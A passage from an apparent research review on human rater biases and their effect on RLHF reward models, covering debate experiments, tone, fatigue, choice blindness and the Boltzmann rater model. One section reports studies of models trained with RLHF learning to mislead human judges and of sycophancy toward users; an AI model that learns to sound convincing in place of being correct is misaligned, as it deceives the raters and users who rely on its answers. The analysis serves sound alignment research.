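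### Can debate correct a judge's beliefs?

Debate should at least expose judges with mistaken beliefs to the other side. Two recent experiments tested this by recording people's answers before and after they heard from AI advisers. Both compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

| Claims about | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
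| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 results come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics each judged factual claims in several sessions. The AI advisers cited sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% but raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

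The judges in Rahman and colleagues' study were easily persuaded, although the paper suggests that an adviser who disagrees with a judge often provokes resistance. When a single adviser opposed a judge's first answer, the judge switched sides in about 60% of sessions. Judges switched 75% of the time when the adviser was right, but they also gave up a correct answer 51% of the time when the adviser was wrong. When the adviser supported their first answer, they abandoned it only 14% of the time.

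In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, with 507 people in total. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each judge then read one short debate on a more specific claim, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could answer the other within a round. The researchers also generated each debate with the order swapped.

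The debate group's improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but the evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than this suggests. The percentages imply only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and the debate group started ten points lower. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a final gap of nine points or more about a quarter of the time. The debate group's final score was not significantly better than guessing. When the last question concerned a related claim the debate had not covered, accuracy was 58.4%, again not significantly above chance.

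Combining judges' votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, helped more. These group votes were correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, though letting judges discuss the debate brought no further improvement. More confident judgments were also more accurate. Keeping only those with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded almost three quarters of the judgments.

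AI models told to hold false beliefs may be poor stand-ins for mistaken people. In a study by Carro and colleagues, debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief in its instructions. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when it was given a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% when it was given a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% when given false beliefs. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated their participants, which reached 78.5% accuracy after debate. A developer who simulates biased judges would need to check each model against real people.

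### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a text's tone affects how well people spot its errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Other instructions asked for technical language or for words a child would understand. One group of online workers scored the texts' overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the texts were. Because tone might change how many errors a model makes, Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

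The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive text. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious text than in text written without special instructions, perhaps because the cautious text was shorter and claimed less, but the workers thought the cautious text contained more. The workers also failed to notice that technically worded answers had fewer factual errors.

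The researchers' own checks are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew the purpose of the study. Cautious instructions also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, although excluding the refusals did not change the conclusions. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that the problem extends beyond English.

Trusting a confident speaker is often sensible, and the confident judges in the debate experiments were right more often. But as with favourable framing, a confident tone stops being a useful sign that an answer is right once training rewards it or a developer asks for it in a one-line instruction, as Hosking and colleagues did.

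Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Some of this correlation may arise because good answers can sound more assured, not because sounding assured raises scores. Texts from Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other texts in the comparison with similar quality ratings. One model isn't enough to show that RLHF caused this, but it is what we would expect if training had made the model sound more confident because raters trust confidence.

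### Length, first impressions and repetition

Length is harder to separate from quality than tone is. In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena added style features to their analysis of votes and found that length mattered more than headings, lists or bold type. Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical tactics in AI debates together shifted human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, but no single tactic, including greater length, had a significant effect on its own. Neither result isolates a preference for length itself, so the size of any such bias is still unknown.

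The halo effect occurs when an overall impression, or one striking quality, influences judgments of unrelated qualities. Thorndike described it in 1920 after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men on separate traits were suspiciously similar. Neither Many Labs project tested it. The best-studied version concerns looks. In 2023, Batres and Shiramizu reported that people in all 11 world regions they examined rated attractive faces as more intelligent and trustworthy. These correlations between ratings of faces support the pattern but don't show what causes it.

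Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect among raters. As an attention check, they sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly judged these answers less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters' first impressions influence their other judgments. Some raters may instead have used "incorrect" to mean that the answer did not fit the question.

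If this is a halo effect, asking raters for separate scores on accuracy, relevance and style will give a developer less information than it seems to. Each score will partly reflect the rater's overall impression of the answer, and averaging the scores won't remove that influence. Having different people judge each quality would stop one rater's impression from affecting every score, but an answer that impresses everyone could still get inflated scores.

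Repetition can also make a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a preregistered study of 567 people, published in 2021, Henderson, Simons and Barr found average truth ratings of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones on a seven-point scale. The effect was smaller after a month but still present. Many earlier studies had also found it, so it is well supported.

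Raters who judge hundreds of answers may see the same popular misconception repeatedly, especially if the models learned from similar text. When one answer in a pair corrects the misconception, raters may find the familiar version more believable. The comparison isn't affected if both answers repeat it. Whether familiarity sways raters in this way is untested in rating work. Researchers could control how often raters see a false claim, then ask them to choose between an answer that repeats it and one that corrects it.

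### More convincing without being more correct

If raters reward tone or familiarity, training could make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) seemed to show this. People made more mistakes when judging whether a model's answers were correct after its RLHF training than before, particularly by accepting wrong answers.

| Task | Judging errors before RLHF | Judging errors after RLHF |
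|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions about stories, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). The software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

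Their retest covers only the general reward model on the story questions and omits the part with human judges. The newer model also explains some of the change, because even with the shortened stories it did not reproduce the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell, although it learned little. The original results are therefore poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. They still illustrate what can happen when the source of reward cannot check the answer, as when a human rater faces work too long or technical to verify.

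Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in systems trained on feedback from their own users, which they distinguish from paid annotators' judgments. Research on sycophancy supports this distinction, since people seem most receptive to flattery about themselves. Outside raters are not the ones being flattered, but they still need the source material to tell a correct answer from one that only sounds confident.

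## Are judgments stable when raters are tired, hurried or have no opinion?

Most of the biases so far push judgments in a particular direction. Tiredness might instead make them less reliable in general, which the Boltzmann model could represent with a lower β. Horter and colleagues already lower β for individual comparisons that look biased, and a developer could do the same for comparisons that raters make late in a shift. But the psychological theory that would best support this is ego depletion, and large replications found almost no effect. Records of real rating work do show signs of fatigue, but these include a drift towards higher scores, which a lower β cannot represent. Other judgments may be unstable because the rater never had an opinion.

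### Does self-control run out?

Ego depletion is the claim that self-control draws on a limited store, so people who have just used self-control do worse on the next task that requires it. Psychologists proposed it in 1998, and a 2010 meta-analysis estimated the effect size (d) at 0.62. If depletion reduced raters' accuracy by that much, someone who normally picks the better answer 75% of the time would pick it 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

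Three projects have since tested the theory in many laboratories at once. Hagger and colleagues ran the first, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues ran the largest, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021). Dang and colleagues ran the third, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021).

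| Project | Laboratories | People | Effect size (d) | Accuracy of a rater who scores 75% when rested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 | 74% |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 | 73% |
| Dang and colleagues | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 | 71% |

Only the third result was statistically significant. It rose to 0.16 when Dang and colleagues left out people who might have responded at random.

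The experiments by Vohs and colleagues most resemble rating work. In 16 laboratories, people wrote a story about a trip, and half had to avoid words containing A or N. Everyone then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon. The harder writing task made almost no difference to the quality of the estimates (d = 0.01). In the other 20 laboratories, people crossed out the letter "e" under simple or complicated rules, then tried to trace figures, some of which were impossible to trace. Those who followed the complicated rules gave up slightly sooner (d = 0.15). Mental effort may therefore make people a little less persistent without making their judgments worse.

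Defenders of the theory say the replications did not deplete people enough. Unsafe Science's *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* makes this argument about an earlier failed replication, citing a reanalysis in which the few people who became depleted behaved as the theory predicts. The argument is weaker against the writing experiment, because people who had to avoid the two letters found the task far more demanding than the others did (d = 3.09).

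Still, across both experiments by Vohs and colleagues, average fatigue rose only from 2.89 to 3.29 on a seven-point scale, much less than it might over a day of rating. The depletion effect seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue, but they reported it after the final task, so struggling with that task could have made them feel tired.

Older studies are a poor guide to the size of the ego-depletion effect. Replication Index's *Is Ego-Depletion Resistant to Replication Failures?* (2022) found that 69% of published results were significant, although the strength of the evidence implied that only 13% should have been. Ego depletion failed to replicate in the two largest projects. A very small effect remains possible, given the third project's result and the significant d of 0.08 that Vohs and colleagues found when they included the participants they had excluded. Neither result justifies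 a large cut in β for raters who have just done something difficult.

### How labels drift during a session

People can get tired whether or not self-control is a limited resource. Thomas and colleagues looked for signs of this in several hundred thousand scores that trained judges gave to web pages for Bing. Scores rose by 1.09 points out of 100 for each hour a judge kept working. Consecutive scores also became more alike, and judges spent less time on each page. Thomas and colleagues suspect that tired judges found it easier to assume a page was adequate than to check it. They also mention that the interface may have made high scores easier to click.

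The time of day mattered more, with average scores ranging from 3.8 points below the overall mean in the small hours to 2.7 above it during the day. Changes in who was working did not explain the pattern. At night, scores fell during a session instead of rising, so tiredness doesn't always make judges more generous. A measure that normally varied by about 0.1 points a day once dropped by nearly 1.5, possibly because a religious festival had left many judges tired or hungry. When Bing collected new labels, the scores returned to normal.

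These shifts are small compared with the differences between judges, but averaging over many judges doesn't remove a shift they share. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most. If judges scored the old version at 4 a.m. and the new one at noon, the new version could score higher just because of the time of day. Developers who compare chatbots by scoring their answers separately face the same risk, and can reduce it by mixing the models' answers within every session.

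Side-by-side comparison offers more protection, because a rater who has become more generous is more generous to both answers. But Shah and colleagues suggest that a tired rater might also stop checking facts and judge by length or tone. In the earlier example, raters picked the better answer 62% of the time. If tiredness halves β, that falls to 56%, and a large panel still picks the better answer. But a large panel picks the worse answer if tiredness instead creates the bias of 0.7 towards it because it is longer. A developer with timestamps could distinguish these cases by checking whether raters choose longer answers more often late in a session.

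Some researchers already account for fatigue in systems that assign work to raters. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tested one such system on simulated raters over two simulated days, with fatigue rising each time a rater passed a set number of labels. The results depend on that assumption about fatigue, which the experiment did not test.

### Does working faster make raters less reliable?

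In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the time of every label as three students judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9. But most of the speedup came before agreement fell, and they spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

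The students' average run of identical labels also grew as the work went on, from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of working on autopilot. However, the final dataset is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, and tweets in those proportions would produce runs averaging 1.6 if randomly ordered. A few more neutral tweets in the later batches could account for the increase.

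The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the students had tests and deadlines, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from fatigue or distraction. The students were supposed to work independently, but all three labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times. They may have been working side by side, which would help explain the near-perfect agreement.

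None of this shows what happens when a developer imposes a time limit, because the students chose their own pace and may have gone faster when the tweets were easy. In the anchoring experiments by Röseler and colleagues, shorter time limits did not move people's estimates closer to the anchor. No study has tested whether a deadline makes raters rely more on length or a confident tone.

Difficulty is also easy to confuse with fatigue. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues surveyed the people who had learned a hard scoring standard and then a second game, and found signs of greater mental strain than in the other groups. This fits their suggestion that fatigue kept these people from applying the standard, but the standard may have been too hard to apply in an unfamiliar game.

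A hard-to-read font is unlikely to make hurried raters think harder, since Klein and colleagues found no such benefit in Many Labs 2. Thomas and colleagues suggest limiting the number of items in a session, which is more sensible, but they did not test whether this improves the labels.

### Does stress change what raters reward?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged distress could change raters' preferences as well as their accuracy. Some people who label data for AI companies spend their days reading about abuse, violence and suicide. The paper suggests that this strain may lead them to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical advice.

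Under the proposed mechanism, if a fraction f of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by fδ. For example, with f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the fitted reward difference rises from zero to 0.12.

Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the effect. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength λ, training can multiply the odds of the favoured answer by up to e^(0.12/λ), which is a factor of 3.3 at λ = 0.1.

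All of these numbers are illustrative. The paper has no direct evidence that strain changes which chatbot answers raters prefer. It relies on reports showing that content moderation and other data work can be distressing. It proposes a way to test the idea, with five predictions and a plan for a pilot study.

The most direct prediction is that the longer raters have been exposed to disturbing material, the more strongly they prefer answers that validate the user. Testing this requires companies' private records of who rated what and when. Outsiders can test other predictions by comparing public models, for example by measuring whether some are especially comforting in conversations about grief or loneliness. But a company might have made its model comforting on purpose, so a difference between models would be weak evidence about the raters. A better test would randomly assign raters to compare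 ordinary answers either before or after reading disturbing material.

### When raters don't notice that their choice has changed

All these explanations assume that raters have a preference that tiredness or stress distorts, but research on choice blindness raises doubts about how firmly people hold their preferences. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapped them, and then asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

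In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers from an existing RLHF dataset. After four of those choices, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why it was better. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, when shown the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

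The true rate of noticing is probably higher than 9%. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected, so complaints about its quality didn't count. Some explanations described the answer the participant had actually chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, some of them only in a final questionnaire. Online workers may also hesitate to tell an employer that its software has made a mistake.

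The original effect has held up well in later studies, although its size varies. Those studies extended it to moral, political and religious views, and Wu reports that people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps involving their moral attitudes. A 2025 study of pupil responses suggests that some people register a swap without mentioning it. None of the follow-ups Wu cites appears to be a direct replication on the scale of Many Labs, and neither Many Labs project included the effect, so its size is still uncertain.

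The experiment mainly casts doubt on raters' stated reasons, a concern for developers who use written explanations to check raters' work or to train an AI to write critiques. It also suggests that raters would be unlikely to catch a software error that recorded the wrong choice. Wu, who also tested how reward models respond to corrupted labels, argues that people who fail to object to a swap leave a corrupted label in the data. But the software recorded their choice before the swap, and in ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers, so an RLHF label would still show what the rater chose after reading both.

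Swaps can affect later judgments too. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face tended to prefer it in later choices, and others in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. A rating site that misreported someone's earlier choices could therefore distort their later ones.

In Wu's study, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels in only 56.1% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. But those labels came from other people, who may have had different tastes, and many of the pairs may have been nearly equal in quality. People who barely preferred one answer to the other would also accept a swap more easily. Wu would have had to show raters the same pairs again later, without deception, to find out whether their individual preferences were stable.

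AI judges do not reliably avoid the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models relied on their own written reasoning to catch the mistake. When DeepSeek-R1 initially gave its choice without written reasoning, it accepted the mistake 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

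### Opinions formed on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings express no preference. They cite a 1964 study by Converse, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many people apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. With constructed preferences, people do form a view, but they form it on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The same person may then choose A over B but give B the higher score.

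Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence from RLHF in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of the rating process and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

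Those 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on what the reply was about. It assumes people have no basis for judging a greeting, so inconsistent scores for greetings count as non-attitudes by definition. But the rater may have had a preference each time, for instance because they compared the greeting with other replies they had just seen.

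A wider count in the same paper has a similar problem. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings discussed under framing, people's scores for two similar requests differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. But the count covers seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged one request to be more harmful in four of them, so a difference in scores was correct for those pairs. Only 7.9% of the ratings for those four pairs put the less harmful request over 15 points higher. People seem to have ranked these requests fairly reliably even when their exact scores varied, and training a reward model mainly requires the ranking.

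Ghafouri and colleagues also report that more inconsistent raters gave requests lower harm ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.65. They take this as evidence that the inconsistency is not random noise, but part of the correlation could come from the scale. A person who scores nearly every request close to 100 has less room to vary than someone who uses the middle of the scale.

### Can the Boltzmann model handle missing opinions?

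The best reply to the argument from non-attitudes is that the Boltzmann model already allows for unstable choices. If someone prefers A in 75% of the contexts in which they might be asked, the model treats this as a moderate preference for A. If they have no preference, it predicts that they will choose each option half the time, and these choices cancel out over many raters. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the first point for constructed preferences, but object that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a choice that depends on wording or order.

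How much this matters depends on how raters without an opinion choose. Suppose that 40% of raters have an opinion and choose A, the better answer, 70% of the time. If the other 60% choose at random, A still wins 58% of the votes. But if they pick B 65% of the time because it is longer, A's share falls to 49%, and the majority prefers the worse answer. Non-attitudes are therefore most harmful in combination with the biases discussed earlier, since a rater without an opinion has no judgment of quality to weigh against length or tone.

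Letting raters say that they have no preference would remove some of these votes, although people trying to seem helpful may still choose an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend repeating a small share of items. In the multilingual study PARIKSHA, people kept the same verdict over 90% of the time when the two answers swapped places. If each verdict is an independent draw from the Boltzmann model, the more likely choice in a typical pair must have a probability of about 95%, which is unlikely if non-attitudes were widespread in that task. Consistent choices aren't necessarily right, though, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will also be perfectly consistent.

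## How should models of rater error change?

To allow for a bias, a developer has to know the direction and size of its effect on raters. Replications give both for some biases, but they usually report effect sizes (d), while a reward model learns from choices. Converting d into choices shows how many labels a bias would change and why adjusting β, the usual way to refine the Boltzmann model, is not enough.

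### From effect sizes to wrong labels

The Boltzmann model is equivalent to supposing that each rater feels a pull towards one answer, made up of β times that answer's true lead plus a random part. The random part follows a logistic distribution, which has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. An effect of size d moves the pull by d standard deviations, which is why the conversion introduced earlier multiplies d by 1.81:

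b = d × π/√3

A bias with the median effect size of the original studies in Many Labs 2 (d = 0.60) would turn a 50–50 choice into a 75–25 one. With the median that Klein and colleagues found in the replications (d = 0.15), the split would be 57–43. These figures are only illustrative, because the medians cover many different kinds of effect, from the effect of copying out a story of wrongdoing (d = 0.00) to correspondence bias (d = 1.82).

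The conversion assumes that d measures a bias's effect on a choice between two answers, but many experiments measure ratings of one item at a time. If a rater's random errors on two answers are independent, they add up when the rater compares the answers, and the same two effects then produce splits of only 66% and 54%.

A bias makes a large panel prefer the worse answer only when the better answer's true reward is higher by less than b/β. How often this happens depends on how far apart the answers are. Suppose that differences in true reward follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that half of the time the worse answer has the feature raters favour.

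| | d = 0.15 | d = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias b | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Lead below which the verdict can reverse, β = 1 | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Share of all verdicts reversed, β = 1 | 11% | 36% |
| Lead below which the verdict can reverse, β = 4 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Share of all verdicts reversed, β = 4 | 3% | 11% |

At β = 1, the replications suggest that a typical bias spoils about a ninth of verdicts, while a developer who relied on the original studies would expect more than a third. Bias also does less harm when raters are careful. If b stays the same as β rises, a large bias at β = 4 does no more harm than a small one at β = 1.

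### Adjusting β for each label

Researchers commonly give each rater their own β, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of RLHF from a statistical perspective. The reward model then learns more from reliable raters than from careless ones. This doesn't correct a bias that most raters share, and could make it worse. If most raters favour longer answers, the few who don't will look unreliable because they disagree with the majority.

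Horter and colleagues go further and give each label its own β. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the answer a rater chose reflects a cognitive bias.
2. A formula, β = logistic(k(θ − D)), converts that estimate into a β for the label.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels, each with its own β.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

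The threshold θ sets how suspicious a label must be before it loses influence, and k sets how abruptly this happens. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.2 then has a β of almost 1, one with D = 0.4 has a β of 0.5, and one with D = 0.6 has a β of about 0.002, so in practice the formula either keeps or discards most labels almost entirely.

When the simulated labels had the default ratio of three biased to one correct, fixed values of β cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 42% to under 2%. With a varying β, the model answered 67.6% of the test questions correctly. Horter and colleagues also tried other ratios. The second column below shows the effect size that would produce each ratio if raters were otherwise evenly split.

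| Biased to correct labels | Equivalent d | Accuracy, β fixed at 1 | Accuracy, varying β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 0.61 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 0.89 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The median original effect in Many Labs 2 would produce almost exactly the default ratio of 3 to 1. The median replication effect would produce 1.3 to 1, which lies between two of the fixed ratios tested. Both figures assume that raters without the bias would split evenly, but they would not have done so here because these questions had correct answers. If three quarters of them would have answered correctly, the bias would need a d of about 1.2 to produce a 3 to 1 majority for the wrong answer. Anchoring on a hint can be that strong, but most of the effects in Many Labs 2 were far weaker.

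The method also raised the accuracy of a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%, and it did not significantly change Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness. On the smaller collection of questions, accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 9–10% with a fixed β. This was about eight points higher than the untrained model's accuracy, but with only 21 test questions, that gain was not significant.

The results depend heavily on whether the judge detects a bias. For the 21 biases it detected with over 85% accuracy, the trained model's accuracy rose by more than 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. When Horter and colleagues added random noise to the judge's estimates, the β values still helped more than they harmed on average, even when the judge was right only 57% of the time. However, they did not retrain the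 models with this noise, and a judge that consistently misses the same biases may do more harm than one that makes random errors.

The judge's scores also relied on information that ordinary rating data would not provide. Horter and colleagues chose θ and k using questions with known answers. For the larger collection, they used 20 examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, then reversed its scores for those biases. In real data, nobody knows which bias, if any, affected a label.

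After this adjustment, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs, higher than the trained model's 67.6% success rate on the test questions. A developer could therefore have let the judge choose the answers and ignored the raters. The method makes more sense when raters know something about quality that the judge does not, but the simulated labels contained no such information.

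### Why a lower β cannot turn a label around

Let x be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Training tries to reduce the label's loss, −log(logistic(βx)), which falls as x rises for any positive β. A lower β makes the slope gentler near x = 0, so the label has less influence, but it still pushes the reward model towards the answer the rater chose.

Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. The reward model will score the correct answer higher only if the β for its label is more than three times the β for each of the others. With five biased labels, it has to be more than five times as large. If all the raters choose the biased answer, no positive β will make the correct answer score higher. In the three-to-one experiment, every training question came with a correct label, so this problem could not arise.

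The same calculation shows why the judge has to assess the chosen answer and not just the question. If the judge reduces β equally for every label on a tricky question, the biased answer keeps its majority. When Horter and colleagues tested a judge that responded only to the question, accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. It was 54.6% when the judge responded to the chosen answer.

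A bias term can reverse a label's direction. If 25% of raters choose the correct answer, its log-odds are −1.1. A developer who knows that the bias term b is −1.6 can subtract it and find that the correct answer leads by 0.5 at β = 1. Selective discounting also risks correcting for a bias that raters don't have. If a judge wrongly discounts every vote for the longer answer, the minority who chose the shorter one will decide the result.

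### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu, whose choice blindness experiment the previous section described, also tested how many wrong labels it takes to degrade a reward model. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. Wu then measured the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers on 8,552 test comparisons with their original labels. The gap halved when Wu swapped the answers in 16.3% of the training comparisons for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

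On evenly matched pairs, a bias at the replicated median would change about 7% of labels, and one at the original median about 25%. The comparison with Wu's swaps is only rough, because those were random. Random swaps in fewer than half of the comparisons weaken a preference without reversing it. If 75% of raters prefer A, randomly swapping 16.3% of their labels reduces A's share to 67% and its apparent lead in log-odds from 1.10 to 0.70. A model trained on less reliable labels should therefore show a smaller gap between scores, which doesn't prove that it ranks answers badly.

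Accuracy changed much less than the signal. The smaller model's accuracy at predicting test preferences fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, and was still above 61% with 30% swapped. Wu considers this dangerous because developers usually check accuracy and would miss the weaker signal.

In a further test, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and graded the selections with a model trained on the original labels. More swaps made the selections worse, and at 50% they were no better than a random pick. Every reward model's top score still rose when there were more answers to choose from, so the selections would have seemed to improve if judged by those scores alone. However, the grading model was trained on ordinary human labels and would share any bias in them.

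Random errors in the labels may also strengthen a systematic error. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward model score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. The reward model seems to rely more on length as the labels carry less information about quality.

Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu argues that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. A bias also changes the most labels on these pairs. But Wu swapped all of their labels, whereas a bias of 0.27 would change about one in fifteen.

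Large errors can go unnoticed. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Telling a preference from a bias

If the Boltzmann model includes a bias term b, more labels cannot separate bias from a real difference in quality. Suppose 62% of raters choose A over B, which gives log-odds of about 0.5. At β = 1, A could be better by 0.5 with no bias, equal to B with a bias of 0.5 in its favour, or worse by 0.2 with a bias of 0.7. More raters would measure the 62% more precisely but would not rule out any of these explanations.

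Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

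Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way;
- the person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds;
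- the person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

A realistic account of human wants and biases requires a longer program. Reversing both the wants and the planner also gives an account that is about as simple, in which people have the opposite values and consistently act against them. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a sufficiently odd one could make any explanation short, and researchers haven't agreed on what "reasonable" means.

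Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions that can't be learned from observing behaviour. But they point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. Some cases need only a modest assumption, such as that an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality. Almost everyone would accept this, and it lets a developer measure position bias by randomising the order of answers. No equally safe assumption exists for length, because longer answers are sometimes better.

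In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated people moving around a grid to collect rewards. Some were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards, and half of the 12 types also made random errors. A learning algorithm inferred the rewards from their movements, and the researchers measured how well an ideal planner would do if it pursued the inferred rewards.

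| How the algorithm treated the simulated people | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann model | 80% |
| Learned their planning from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned planning and rewards together, starting from near-perfect planning | 85–86% |
| Learned planning and rewards together, with no such starting point | Between −4% and 3% |

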